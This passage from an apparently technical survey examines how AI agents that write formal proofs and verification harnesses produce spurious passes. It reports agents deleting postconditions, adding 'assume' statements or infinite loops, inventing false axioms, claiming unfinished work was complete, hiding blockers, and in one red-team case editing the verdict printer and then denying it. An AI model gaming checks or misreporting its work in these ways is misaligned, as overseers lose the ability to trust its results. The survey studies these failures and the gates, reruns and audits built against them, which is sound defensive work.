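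*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) documents cheats that appeared when language models wrote Verus proofs for a project that produced 6.9 million verified Rust programs as training data. The most common cheat was to change the specification. In one example, the language model deleted the keyword `ensures`, which turned every postcondition into a precondition. Verus then no longer checked that the function established those conditions and instead required its callers to prove them before calling it.

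In another cheat, the language model put the postcondition in an `assume` statement at the end of the function, so Verus accepted it without proof. The least obvious cheat was in a function that should return the running maximum of a list. The language model added an infinite loop just before the return. Execution never reaches the return, so any claim about the returned value is vacuously true, and Verus reported success. Verus now requires every loop to have an expression that shows it will end.

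Checking the callers would reveal the deleted `ensures`, as it would BMC-Agent's tightened preconditions. The endless loop would also mislead a bounded model checker run without unwinding assertions, because no run within the bound reaches the code after the loop. The paper says that smaller language models are especially prone to such cheats but doesn't report how often they occurred.

### A race that the agent declared acceptable

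The evidence on model checkers themselves is less systematic. Hillel Wayne, a TLA+ consultant, tried Claude 3.7 as an agent and described the results in *AI is a gamechanger for TLA+ users* (2025), an issue of his newsletter Computer Things. The agent was good at reading counterexamples, including some with more than 20 steps, and could explain what had gone wrong, but its repairs were less reliable.

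Some of the counterexamples came from race conditions, where the outcome depends on which process acts first, as with the two printer programs. The agent often proposed to "fix" the race by changing the property to permit it. At other times it proposed a constraint that ruled out races. Wayne objects that races happen because nothing coordinates the processes, so a specification has to describe the mechanism that prevents them, such as the printers' indivisible check-and-raise step. A constraint that excludes the bad order also makes the check pass, but programmers can't implement it.

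Wayne also asked the agent to suggest properties of its own, and almost all were trivial, uninteresting or too closely tied to implementation details. The agent also regularly invented invalid commands for running the checker. Some of its bad repairs may have been honest mistakes. Wayne suspected that they came from a lack of information, and that a design document stating that the processes can't coordinate might have prevented them.

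Wayne gives no counts, and Claude 3.7 is far weaker than current language models, but newer agents still make repairs of this kind. Specula's agent made its Kudu-Raft model fit a recording by letting servers delete committed entries, and BMC-Agent's guard rejected 95 tightened preconditions. Both systems caught the bad repairs because their designers had expected them.

### Invented axioms in a cryptographic library

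*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) gives the most detailed account of an agent's spurious successes. In it, Sun, Fong and colleagues describe CryptoProver, a system in which a coding agent writes Verus proofs. They began with a verified copy of curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve cryptography that the messaging app Signal uses. They kept the code, the specifications and the trusted axioms, but replaced every proof with `admit()`, which tells Verus to accept a claim without proof. This left 1,178 claims for the agent to prove.

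An early version of the system ran for 52 hours and cost $1,452. The agent reported success on 97.1% of the library, but an audit found 11 proofs that rested on axioms the agent had invented, ten of which were false. Five other proofs worked in their own modules but broke proofs elsewhere. Verus's output for the module being verified showed neither problem.

One of the false axioms concerned compression, the step that encodes a point on the curve as a string of bytes. It had no precondition and stated that any bytes are the correct encoding of any point. Applying it to one point and two different byte strings implies that the strings are equal, and from that contradiction Verus can prove anything. Only 16 of the 1,178 cases were bad, but a single contradictory axiom can invalidate every proof that uses it.

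Sun, Fong and colleagues separate capability failures from trust failures. In a capability failure, the agent can't finish the proof within its budget. Some of these failures happened because sessions ran so long that the agent's work deteriorated, or because old notes about failed attempts led the agent to give up too soon in a new session. In a trust failure, the agent reports success, but the result fails an acceptance check or breaks the rules of the experiment. Trust failures are harder to notice because the proof looks finished.

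The invented axioms look more like reward hacking than inability, though honest mistakes in stating the properties probably contributed. All those that the researchers traced came from long sessions. When they made the agent try to prove the 11 axioms as it had stated them, it proved none. In a fresh session, the same language model found correct versions of all 11 properties and proved them for $45.

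The agent's instructions contained three relevant rules: leave the specification unchanged, add no axioms and break no other module. Only the rule about the specification had software behind it, and it held through all 451 rounds of work. The agent broke both of the others. The researchers concluded that rules need mechanical checks, which they call gates, and built eight of them:

| What the agent might do | Gate that rejects it | Closest equivalent with a model checker |
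|---|---|---|
| Report a proof as finished while a placeholder remains | ADMIT-COUNT: the number of placeholders must fall | Reporting a property that the checker never checked |
| Invent an axiom | AXIOM-DRIFT: no new axiom names | Adding an assumption |
| Weaken the specification | SPEC-DRIFT: the specification must match the original exactly | Weakening an invariant or postcondition |
| Break another module | SIBLING-VERUS: every edited file must verify | Tightening a precondition beyond what callers guarantee |
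| Alter the verifier's settings or the surrounding software | TOOLING-DRIFT: these files must stay the same | Turning off unwinding assertions |
| Copy the original proof from the project's history | GIT-RECOVERY: no commands that read old source code | None |
| Edit a protected file | FROZEN-EDIT: protected files must stay the same | Editing the code under check |
| Skip a proof with `assume` or a similar construct | FORBIDDEN-CONSTRUCT: no more of these than before | Adding an assumption that no input meets |

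A copied proof is still valid, so copying the original would not be a spurious success. The gate against copying exists because the experiment was meant to measure whether the agent could write proofs itself.

Most of the other gates would carry over to model checking, but the ban on new axioms would not. CryptoProver can forbid new axioms because the trusted library already contains every axiom the proof needs. A verification harness for a single function usually needs some new assumptions about its callers, so a system like BMC-Agent has to judge whether each refinement is admissible.

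### Success reported without a verdict

Sun, Fong and colleagues also gave the task to Claude Fable 5 in the ordinary Claude Code agent, without CryptoProver's gates, search tools or control software. This time the agent had to write the internal specifications as well as the proofs. It stopped after 7.4 hours and $1,117 and said the work was complete, but five compiler errors and two verification errors remained. Its last successful Verus checks had covered individual modules, and it ended the session while the check of the whole library was still running, so no Verus result supported its claim. With CryptoProver, the same language model finished the task with no errors. Each setup was run only once, so the result shows that a strong agent can make such a claim, but not how often it will.

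An agent can also mislead by failing to report an obstacle that stopped part of its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has a section on "blocker deception".

In model checking, the obstacle could be a checker that isn't installed, a source file that the harness couldn't include or a run that timed out. If an agent summarises the other checks but omits the one that timed out, the verification looks complete. Ordinary software can remove this risk by recording every verdict, including the inconclusive ones, as in BMC-Agent. Telling the agent to mention every obstacle is a weaker remedy, because an agent can break a rule that no software enforces, as the cryptographic-library campaign shows.

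### What repeated attempts do

Agents rarely stop at the first failure, so even a small chance of a spurious pass can add up. Suppose each attempt passes genuinely with probability g, passes spuriously with probability s and otherwise fails. The attempts are independent, and the agent stops at the first pass. The chance that it ends with a spurious pass within n attempts is

s + (1 − g − s)s + … + (1 − g − s)ⁿ⁻¹s = s/(g + s) × [1 − (1 − g − s)ⁿ]

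The chance of ending with a genuine pass is the same expression with g in place of the s on top. The part in square brackets cancels when one is divided by the sum of both, so the spurious share of all passes is

s / (g + s)

however many attempts the agent may make. With g = 0.08 and s = 0.02, the share is 0.02/0.10, or 20%.

More attempts still produce more spurious passes, because they produce more passes of both kinds. And if the task is impossible, so that g = 0, every pass is spurious:

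| Attempts allowed | Genuine pass | Spurious pass | No pass | Spurious pass on an impossible task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 2% | 90% | 2% |
| 10 | 52% | 13% | 35% | 18% |
| 50 | 80% | 20% | 0.5% | 64% |

The figure of 64% is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰. On these assumptions, an agent that rarely cheats on any single attempt will usually end up with a false pass if it gets 50 attempts at an impossible task. Verification is impossible whenever the program really contains the fault, since no honest check can show that it doesn't, and this is the case people run a checker to catch. Ten of the 11 axioms that CryptoProver's agent invented were also impossible to prove as stated.

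The constant share applies only to tasks with the same g and s. Suppose half of a project's functions are correct, with the probabilities above, and the other half contain a fault that makes a genuine pass impossible. The share of passes that are spurious rises from a third with one attempt per function to 51% with 50 attempts, because most of the correct functions pass early and the later attempts go mainly to the faulty ones.

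Lowering s helps more than limiting the attempts. If an acceptance check caught nine out of ten spurious passes, s would fall from 0.02 to 0.002. About 2% of the passes for the correct functions would then be spurious, and the chance of a false pass in 50 attempts at an impossible task would drop to about 10%. Cutting the attempts from 50 to 10 also reduces false passes on impossible tasks, but it loses more than a third of the genuine passes.

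Real attempts aren't independent, because the agent reads the error from each failure. This can raise g, which is the purpose of the loop. It can also raise s if the agent runs out of legitimate ideas or its session becomes too long, as happened with the invented axioms.

### The 4/δ bound

A theorem about such loops might seem to remove the worry. Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, model the work as four stages: writing code, compiling it, finding invariants and running the solver. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ. After a success the process moves to the next stage, and after a failure it tries the same stage again. A stage then takes 1/δ attempts on average, so all four take

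1/δ + 1/δ + 1/δ + 1/δ = 4/δ

If half of all attempts succeed (δ = 0.5), the process needs eight attempts on average. For any δ above zero, it reaches the final state, named "Verified", with probability 1.

The result is useful for setting budgets and timeouts, but it doesn't show that a verification is genuine. In the calculation above, an attempt at the last stage gets the process to "Verified" with probability g + s, because the theorem applies to genuine and spurious passes alike. For an impossible task with s = 0.02, the process still reaches "Verified", after an average of 50 attempts at the last stage. A cheating agent would appear to perform better, because each shortcut raises δ and shortens the expected time.

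The theorem also assumes that δ stays constant, that earlier attempts have no influence and that a failure never sends the process back to an earlier stage. In practice, a counterexample from the solver often means that the code or the invariant has to change. Dantas and colleagues report over 90,000 trials that closely match the prediction. These were simulations that drew random numbers according to the same assumptions, so they confirm the arithmetic but don't show that any real agent behaves this way. The paper suggests monitoring the success rate in use and resetting the agent's context when that rate falls, which would catch an agent that starts failing more often but not one that passes the checks by cheating.

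### When a pass becomes a training reward

With repeated attempts, the loop selects among the outputs of an unchanged language model. Training changes the language model to produce more of whatever earned a reward, which can raise s itself. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* reports that without a filter for cheats, a language model will "cheat more and more". Cheating proofs that verify enter the training data for the next round.

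*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) shows what happens when the specification is flawed. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to write Dafny programs for programming tasks from the vericoding benchmark. A program earned a reward of 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it compiled but failed to verify, and 0 otherwise. The software compared the preconditions and postconditions with the originals and gave no reward if the model changed them or disabled the verifier.

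On tasks held out from training, the average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum. Even if every failed program earned the partial reward, at least 53% of the programs must have passed verification. But Tan found that many of the outputs were very short and hardly changed from one checkpoint to the next.

One task, about packing cowbells, had this postcondition:

```
ensures result >= 0
```

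The language model broke no rules by writing a program that returned 0. The verifier correctly accepted the program because 0 is not negative, and it earned full reward without packing anything.

Another task was to compute the remaining area of a farm. The specification included a helper function that computed the answer, and the postcondition required the result to equal the helper's output. The language model called the helper. Tan counts this as specification hacking too, because the language model learned nothing about writing the algorithm. As verification, though, this case differs from the cowbell program, because if the helper is correct, the returned area is also correct and the proof establishes the intended property.

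Tan counts a pass as a strict success if it leaves the specification unchanged and uses no forbidden construct. The hack rate is the share of passes that fail this test. By these definitions, the cowbell program is a strict success, because the measures do not detect an agent that exploits a specification that was already too weak.

The diagnosis is based on five validation tasks whose outputs the training software had logged, so it doesn't show how much of the 58.1% came from hacking. Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all the benchmark's Dafny tasks for faithfulness, leaked solutions and difficulty, and kept 1,149 of 2,334. Training on these gave a best held-out reward of 24.7%, which fell to 9.7% by the end of the run. The comparison with the earlier 58.1% is only suggestive, because the new tasks were also harder and more varied and used a different answer format.

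In a later experiment, Tan penalised cheating and gave a larger language model up to four attempts per task, with Dafny's error messages after each failure. By the end, the model passed 31.1% of held-out tasks, almost always on the first attempt. In a sample of 800 training runs, 242 passed on the first attempt. Only 14 of the other 558 passed later, and in more than half of those 558 the model eventually submitted an almost empty answer. Some of this drop is expected, because the tasks left after a first failure are harder on average. But the chance of success was clearly not the same for every task and attempt, although the 4/δ bound assumes it is.

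## Checks that a result must pass before it is accepted

An acceptance check is a test outside the agent's control that a result must pass before it is accepted. CryptoProver's agent followed the one rule that software enforced but broke the two that were only in its instructions. Each check detects only some kinds of false success, so most systems combine several.

Every check also adds something that can be wrong. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted result to be reliable. When CBMC passes the binary search function from the first section, the trusted base includes the property, the harness, CBMC's translation of C into a formula, the solver and the script that reports the verdict.

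### Rerunning the checker from a clean copy

Someone other than the agent can confirm a reported pass by rerunning the checker from files that the agent could not change. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) does this for a benchmark of 43 software projects in Lean, where agents write the proofs and, in one mode, the code as well. Markers in each file show which parts the agent may fill in. The grading software copies only those parts into a fresh copy of the project and compiles it, so if the agent weakened a specification elsewhere, the original is restored. With a model checker, the rerun should also use a preset command line, so that the agent can't lower the bound or switch off the unwinding assertions.

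A clean rerun of the checker reveals when an agent has reported a pass that the checker never returned. It would have caught Claude Fable 5's false claim that it had finished the cryptographic library, because the files still contained errors. It can't catch mistakes in the part the agent was allowed to write, such as contradictory assumptions in a harness.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write all the code and proofs, and nothing an agent reports about its own work counts as evidence. A separate agent rebuilds everything from scratch and reruns every test before accepting the work. In one incident that shows why this is necessary, an agent told to attack the system changed the function that prints the verdict, then stated in its final report that it had created nothing.

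However, the separation was incomplete because the protective software ran under the same operating-system account as the agents. Philipp acknowledges that an agent could deliberately disable it. A rerun also has to test something. In one case, a script meant to compare files had the wrong file names, so it compared nothing until the agent in charge of accepting work noticed.

### Comparing the specification with the original

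If an agent receives a specification, software can check that the same specification comes back. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, built such a check into the training of language models that write verified programs. One of their examples is a function that searches an array for a value x and returns a position i. It has three postconditions:

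- i lies between 0 and the length of the array.
- If i is less than the length, position i holds x.
- No position before i holds x.

Returning the length means x is not in the array. If the language model deleted the third postcondition, a program that always returned the length without looking at the array would pass verification.

The check parses both specifications and compares them clause by clause. It ignores formatting and clause order, but rejects the result if the language model has weakened, strengthened, dropped or added a clause. The language model may still add assertions inside the function's body, because the verifier has to prove them. It may not add a precondition, because that would exclude inputs from the task.

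A second check scans for constructs that tell the verifier to accept a claim without proof, such as assumptions and axioms, and ignores any that were already in the original. Ma and colleagues point out that this scan is weaker than the comparison, which uses the right specification as its reference. The scan relies on a list of forbidden constructs and will miss any that the list omits.

A list of permitted items is safer. Vero's grader accepts a proof only if each axiom it depends on is one of Lean's three standard axioms or has been approved by a curator for that project. This rule rejected 368 results, most of which used a legitimate Lean command that has the compiler carry out a calculation instead of Lean's small proof-checking kernel. The claim was true in the example Ye and colleagues give, so a rejection doesn't show that an agent cheated.

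Checking for forbidden axioms does not catch every meaningless proof. For a library that finds the shortest path through a network, one agent defined the function as "whatever answer the specification requires" and attached a real algorithm for the computer to run instead. The proof was then true by definition and showed nothing about the algorithm. Ordinary testing would not have exposed this, because the program's output matched the reference on all 20,440 networks tried. The grader now bans the feature that allows the substitution.

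In the training runs by Ma and colleagues, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the combined audit at the start, depending on the size of the language model. A program that failed the scan for unproved claims received less reward than no submission. By the end, the failure rate for the largest language model was near zero on one benchmark and 0.4% on another. Ma and colleagues conclude that the language model stops using these tricks once they are no longer rewarded. The lower failure rate can't confirm this, because it would also fall if the language model used a trick that the audit doesn't check for. In one logged episode, no program could meet the contract, so the language model inserted an assumption and the verifier reported every obligation proved. When the audit rejected the program, the language model considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass.

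The comparison also needs a good original specification. The program that returned 0 for the cowbell task would pass the comparison because its specification was unchanged. When an agent writes its own harness, there is no original to compare against, so a person first has to review and freeze the harness. The comparison can then detect later changes to the reviewed version.

### Listing every assumption

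An agent that writes a harness usually has to add assumptions, but software can make each one visible. In the system Philipp describes, every result comes with a trust manifest, which lists each claim accepted without proof and each program whose output is unchecked, with a reason for each. A tool compares the claims in the code with those in the manifest and rejects the result if they differ.

For a bounded check, the list would cover the preconditions, the stubs, the loop bounds and any built-in checks that are switched off. Sun and colleagues report BMC-Agent's clean results as holding under such conditions. Kolyakov and colleagues found that existing projects also use execution bounds and environment models extensively, so the list will rarely be empty.

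A manifest exposes assumptions that an agent added without saying so, but a reader must still know enough to recognize a false assumption that comes with a plausible reason. Readers can also miss that two assumptions contradict each other. Software can test for this by keeping the harness and replacing the property with an obviously false one, such as "1 = 2". If the check still passes, no permitted run reaches the property, and the original pass was vacuous.

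Model checkers have long had more refined tests of this kind. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces them to 2001 work by Beer and colleagues on vacuity, where a property passes because the condition it depends on never occurs. Commercial model checkers now check for vacuity as a standard step, but *Bounded Loops* finds no equivalent for the hand-written tests that most agent systems rely on.

Replacing the property catches only complete vacuity. It would not expose the overly tight precondition on VibeOS's calloc, which still allows a few inputs.

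### Planting faults

A property that would pass whatever the program did is worthless. One way to detect such a property is mutation testing, which involves deliberately breaking the program with a small change and rerunning the checker with the property unchanged. If the broken version passes, the property or its assumptions may be too weak.

*Spec-Harness* (2026) gives a suitable example, a function that swaps the case of a letter:

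```
changeCase(c):
    if c is a lower-case letter: return its capital
    if c is a capital letter: return its lower-case form
    otherwise: return c
```

A language model wrote a specification for it, and the verifier accepted the function. The precondition was that c lies between "A" and "z" in the character table, which excludes "+", "~" and the digits. The postcondition was that a lower-case letter produces some capital letter. A strong version has no precondition and requires each letter to produce its own counterpart and every other character to stay the same. Four planted faults separate the two:

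| Planted fault | Weak property | Strong property |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-case letters stay unchanged | Fails | Fails |
| Every lower-case letter becomes "A" | Passes | Fails |
| Capital letters stay unchanged | Passes | Fails |
| "+" becomes "-" | Passes | Fails |

The weak version catches only one of the four faults. The postcondition must be stronger to catch the second and third, and the precondition, which excludes "+", must be weaker to catch the last.

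Planted faults test a model checker's settings as well as the property. If someone added an out-of-bounds write to the tenth pass of the login program's loop, CBMC would still report success with a bound of 8 and no unwinding assertions. This would show that the search stops too early.

*SWE-Proof* (2026), a collection of formal specifications for real software issues, applied the method by planting 25,457 single changes in reference programs. The verifiers rejected all but 294. Of the 2,133 sets of code and specification, 137 let at least one planted fault through.

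These counts can understate or overstate how much a specification checks. A change can leave the program's behaviour exactly as it was, in which case the altered version should pass and the specification shouldn't lose credit. In the changeCase example, one altered program failed only because the verifier couldn't prove an unrelated range check, so even an empty specification got some credit. A model checker reports which property failed, so software can ignore such failures.

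The main weakness of planting faults is that it tests only for those faults. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes a task to pick the odd numbers out of a list. A fault-planting method accepted a specification that didn't require the numbers to stay in order, presumably because no planted fault reordered them. The paper's own method, which checks specifications against ordinary tests, rejected that specification.

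Planted faults also do not show where a program's logic came from. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one agent formalises a set of eligibility rules and another writes a program to match, so that their agreement can be evidence that both understood the rules. The second agent can satisfy the verifier by calling the first agent's formula. The proof is then valid, but it reflects only the first agent's reading of the rules. A separate audit therefore searches the program for such calls.

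### Proving that a task is impossible

If someone can prove beforehand that no program can meet a specification, the agent need not attempt the task, because any pass would be spurious. Without such a proof, the agent can be given the option to report that it could not meet the specification.

Vero's audit mechanism offers such a way out. An agent may submit a proof that the task is defective, in one of three forms:

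- The reference program violates the specifications it is supposed to meet.
- No program can satisfy a particular specification S, or in symbols ¬∃p S(p).
- Each specification in a set is satisfiable alone, but no program satisfies them all.

An example of the third kind would be a pair of specifications, one requiring a list to be empty and the other requiring the same list to contain an element. Lean checks these proofs like any others, so nobody has to trust the agent's claim that a task is impossible. While preparing the benchmark, Ye and colleagues used this method to find and correct several errors that manual review had missed. The method can't catch a specification that is wrong but satisfiable, such as the cowbell task's requirement that the result be at least 0.

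*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) looks for conflicts between a programming task's written description and its tests. It cites a case where someone had altered a test so that it contradicted the description. The coding agent removed a security defence that the task explicitly required, then reported that all tests passed.

SpecGuard checks for conflicts between a task's description and its tests before a coding agent starts. One agent turns the description into an executable Lean specification without seeing the tests, because it might otherwise copy their mistakes. A second agent translates the tests into Lean, and a third connects the two translations. If the specification and a test require different answers in the same situation, Lean proves that no program can satisfy both. The proof is a short calculation because each test uses particular values. The hard part is making sure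 that the two translations describe the same situation.

Biyani and Dvijotham altered the tests of 349 real programming tasks and compared SpecGuard with a language model that judged the tasks directly, by a majority of five votes. Both used GPT-5.6 Sol:

| | SpecGuard | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Altered tasks wrongly cleared | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Altered tasks left undecided | 34.9% | 0% |
| Unaltered tasks wrongly flagged | 6.0% | 2.3% |

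SpecGuard found a conflict in 57.0% of the altered tasks and proved it in 51.1%. With Claude Fable 5, the detection rate was 72.8%. The rate of wrongly cleared tasks is low largely because SpecGuard left other tasks undecided. Holding back the undecided tasks too would stop about 92% of the altered tasks, but also about 24% of the sound ones.

A proof also covers only the formal translations, which may not be faithful to the originals. People who examined 60 of the proved conflicts judged 52 of the translations faithful, two weak and six spurious. Biyani and Dvijotham traced 69% of 99 wrong verdicts to the step that connects the specification to the tests, and none to Lean's checking. Of 22 conflicts that arose naturally in public projects, SpecGuard detected nine and proved eight of those. It wrongly cleared one other and left the remaining twelve undecided.

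### Certificates for a solver's answer

All these checks rely on a verifier, which is itself a large program that can be wrong. If it reports a false counterexample, running that counterexample usually exposes the error, but a false pass produces no counterexample to run.

A certificate fills this gap. The solver writes down the steps by which it ruled out every possibility, and a small independent program checks them. Suppose x and y can each be true or false, and a formula requires all four of these statements to hold:

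1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

A certificate that no values work needs only two more lines:

5. x (from 1 and 2)
6. contradiction (from 3, 4 and 5)

To check line 5, the program assumes that x is false. Statement 1 then requires y to be true and statement 2 requires it to be false, so x must be true. For line 6, the program takes x as true and finds that statements 3 and 4 cannot both hold, whatever the value of y. The solver may have searched for hours to find these steps, but the checking program only follows them, so it can be small enough for someone to prove it correct.

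Philipp had agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, build this kind of check for Verus, which relies on the solver z3. The agents extended z3 to write certificates and built two separate checkers, both proved correct. These checkers and a third tool, for queries about individual bits, certified all 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages. The process took about as long as Verus's own verification.

The packages were 17 small examples and the three checking programs. None came from outside the project, so the result doesn't indicate how many queries from ordinary software the system could certify. Solver errors are still a real problem. Comparisons made during the project exposed faults in three existing certificate checkers and five solvers. One of the solvers was z3, which reported that a formula about finite sets had no solution when it did, though Verus doesn't produce formulas of that type.

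### A validator that reported full success

A certificate shows that a formula has no solution, but not that the formula represents the right problem. Philipp reports a case in which a solver ignored some commands in its input and produced a valid certificate for a different problem.

The agents therefore built a validator for the last step of Verus's translation. It recomputes the query from Verus's records and compares the result with what z3 received. Reviewing agents examined the formal definitions behind the validator six times before the definitions were frozen. The definitions failed four of those reviews, even though the validator reported full success in every round.

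The reviewers found several ways for the system to accept a false claim. The most serious was that two trusted components could read the same text differently. A reviewer wrote an input that exploited this, and the system reported a false proof as both validated and certified. The agents' own tests had all passed. After the repair, the two components agreed on a million random inputs and a million altered ones.

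Philipp then planted faults in the system's defences to see which would get through. The certificate checkers rejected every false certificate, but the ordinary software that enforced the rules had six gaps. For instance, it stopped agents from changing a frozen specification with the editing tools but not with other commands. It also let through all seven planted tests that checked nothing. The validator worked, but no software required its use, and the agents had run it only because of their instructions. The repaired system stopped every planted fault, though the repairs were written with those faults in mind.

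Certificates removed the solvers from the trusted base. It still includes the compilers, the programs that read the input, the tools that enforce the rules, the specifications and the part of Verus that first translates the Rust code. In the version used, this translation step had three known bugs, each of which lets a program "prove" a false claim. Certificates don't catch these bugs, because z3 correctly answers the faulty query that the translation produces.

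### A trusted base written out in full

*ProsaBuddy* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an acceptance check can add to the trusted base. ProsaBuddy is a set of agents that write Rocq proofs about real-time systems, for example that a job will always meet its deadline. Rocq has a small kernel that checks every proof, and nothing else needs to be trusted to establish that a proof is valid. But the kernel doesn't check that the statement proved is the one the user wanted, so an agent could change the statement or add an axiom.

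ProsaBuddy audits each submission in a separate process. It compiles the file, checks that the proof contains only commands that advance the proof or look something up, and confirms that nothing outside the proof has changed except imports from two approved libraries. The audit catches altered statements and invented axioms, but it sometimes rejects a valid proof.

The audit examines the source file, not the finished proof that the kernel receives, so its conclusion is right only if the file accurately reflects that proof. Liu and colleagues therefore list the following as trusted: the kernel, the compiler, the permitted proof commands, the approved libraries, the tool that parses the file and the audit script. They state that nobody has formally verified the audit. The search tools that the agents use while writing proofs aren't on the list, because a wrong answer from one can waste time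 but can't get a bad proof accepted.

A similar list for BMC-Agent would be longer, because it would have to include the contracts of every function whose callers the agent analysed, along with the scan that found those callers.

### Agents as reviewers

The mechanical checks cannot determine whether a specification means what somebody intended. A reviewing agent can at least read the requirements and look for a case that the specification or the program gets wrong.

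*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of such reviews on ordinary coding tasks by comparing 17 ways of checking an agent's work across seven language models. In the best group of methods, a separate reviewing agent started with a fresh context, ran its own tests and returned its findings for repair. This raised accuracy by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on one benchmark and 3.9 to 6.6 on another, for at most 25% more cost. Telling the original agent that its work was not finished raised accuracy by 2.1 to 6.2 points, but cost 48% to 76% more.

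In one task, an agent rewrote a COBOL program in Python, and the new version passed all the agent's tests. The reviewer tried a subtraction with a negative result and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign where the COBOL record format has none. The agent reproduced the error and fixed it. Even with the best form of review, more than a third of attempts on that benchmark failed.

A reviewer's objection is easy to check if it comes with a failing case, as this one did. An approval comes without one, so it may mean either that the work is correct or that the reviewer missed an error, and a second run may give a different answer. A deterministic test gives the same answer every time, and its code shows exactly what it covers. The test can still be wrong, but people can plant faults to learn what it misses, and what they learn will still hold the next time it runs.

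Adding reviewers helps less when they tend to miss the same faults. If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults, both miss 4% if their errors are independent, but 20% if they miss the same faults. Philipp used language models from a single family and warns that separate contexts don't make their errors independent. The judge that SpecGuard outperformed had five votes and still cleared 39.8% of the altered tasks. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, going from one reviewer to four raised accuracy only from 62.7% to 65.8%, although some of the remaining failures may have been errors that the coding agent couldn't repair.

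Reviewers are most useful where no test exists yet. The frozen specification for one of the certificate checkers in Philipp's system requires that whatever the checker accepts is correct, but not that it accepts every valid certificate. A version that rejected some valid certificates would therefore pass every mechanical check. Only a reader who asks what the specification leaves out can notice this, and Philipp assigns the final judgement to a human. When a reviewing agent finds a concrete counterexample, the system keeps it as a permanent test, so later versions must reject it even if no other reviewer thinks of it.

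## What the checker adds to an agent working alone

Comparing an agent that runs CBMC with an engineer who runs it without an agent shows what the agent contributes, while comparing it with an agent that looks for bugs without CBMC shows what the checker contributes. The published evidence isolates the agent's contribution more clearly than the checker's.

### BMC-Agent against CBMC alone

Sun and colleagues compared the two on tasks from SV-COMP, a yearly competition for program verifiers. Each task asks whether a program can ever call a function named `reach_error`, and comes with the correct answer.

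The easier set had 27 tasks from a C library by Amazon Web Services: 20 safe programs, in which the error is unreachable, and seven in which it is reachable. CBMC alone proved 18 of the safe programs and found all seven errors. BMC-Agent, running the same CBMC, got the same results and left the same two programs undecided. CBMC can handle most of these programs whole, so BMC-Agent included the real body of every called function and gave CBMC practically the same query as CBMC had when run alone.

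The harder set had 29 Linux driver tasks, each with 0.18 to 1.74 MB of C code spread over many functions. The error is reachable in all 29.

| Tool | Errors reached | Wrongly declared safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMC-Agent with CBMC | 18 | 0 | 11 |
| BMC-Agent with ESBMC | 15 | 0 | 14 |
| CPAchecker alone | 13 | 0 | 16 |
| CBMC alone | 10 | 0 | 19 |
| ESBMC alone | 10 | 1 | 18 |

BMC-Agent reached 18 errors, including all ten that CBMC reached when run by itself, so the two differ on eight tasks, all in BMC-Agent's favour. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all eight favouring the same tool would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 128. Both used the same engine, so the gain probably comes from how BMC-Agent split each driver into smaller queries and configured them, and perhaps partly from the extra runs this required. CPAchecker, which refines abstractions,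 and ESBMC run by itself each reached some errors that BMC-Agent missed.

Every program in this set is faulty, so the set can't reveal false alarms or show whether an agent helps to prove a large driver safe. The only safe programs in the comparison were in the easier set, where the agent made no difference to CBMC's results.

BMC-Agent's advantage over plain CBMC more likely comes from having contracts at all, and from choosing what goes into each query, than from the quality of the contracts. Sun and colleagues also had BMC-Agent write annotations for 251 C programs and passed them to the deductive verifier Frama-C. With the same language model and five attempts each, BMC-Agent succeeded on 209 programs and AutoSpec, a specialised annotation writer, on 219. On 120 Java programs, BMC-Agent solved 112 and SpecGen, another specialised system, solved 116. BMC-Agent therefore writes contracts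 about as well as specialised systems do.

### BMC-Agent against FM-Agent

FM-Agent also checks functions against contracts, but its language model does the reasoning. Sun and colleagues ran both systems on the VibeOS kernel and read the source code behind every report. They counted a report only if it showed a concrete bug that the operating system could reach.

FM-Agent produced 120 candidate bugs, of which 20 were real, so a reviewer would read six reports for every real bug. BMC-Agent produced 43, of which 21 were real, or about two reports for every real bug.

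The totals are almost equal, but they count different things. FM-Agent reports on whole functions, so its 20 bugs are in 20 functions. BMC-Agent reports on individual properties and can find several bugs in one function, so its 21 bugs are in 13 functions. Only four functions are on both lists. The kinds of bug also differ:

| Kind of bug | Example | FM-Agent | BMC-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Shifting a byte into the sign bit of a number | 11 | 13 |
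| Memory bounds and pointers | The program loader writes past the end of its target | 2 | 7 |
| Broken promises to callers, or steps in the wrong order | The sound driver reports success after part of the playback failed | 6 | 0 |
| Message formats | The network code uses a packet's length field without checking it | 1 | 1 |

CBMC is good at checking the exact behaviour of numbers and memory, and BMC-Agent found nearly all its bugs there. FM-Agent's English contracts can easily state that a function must report a failure. BMC-Agent could check this too if its language model wrote a suitable postcondition, so its zero in the third row is due more to the postconditions its model wrote than to any limit of CBMC.

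The comparison doesn't isolate the checker's effect, because the two systems also differ in how they derive contracts and test suspected bugs. Sun and colleagues note that the FM-Agent release they used has no equivalent of BMC-Agent's replay on the target system. Ding and colleagues, however, describe FM-Agent as reporting a suspected bug only after a test of the whole program has triggered it. If the 120 candidates include suspected bugs that no test had triggered, more than 17% of the reports a user of the full system would see are real bugs.

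The EVIDENT experiment on Android drivers is a cleaner test of whether the verdict should come from the analyser or the model, because only the source of the final verdict changed. The analyser did better than GPT-5.5.

### What BMC-Agent loses without its language-model judgements

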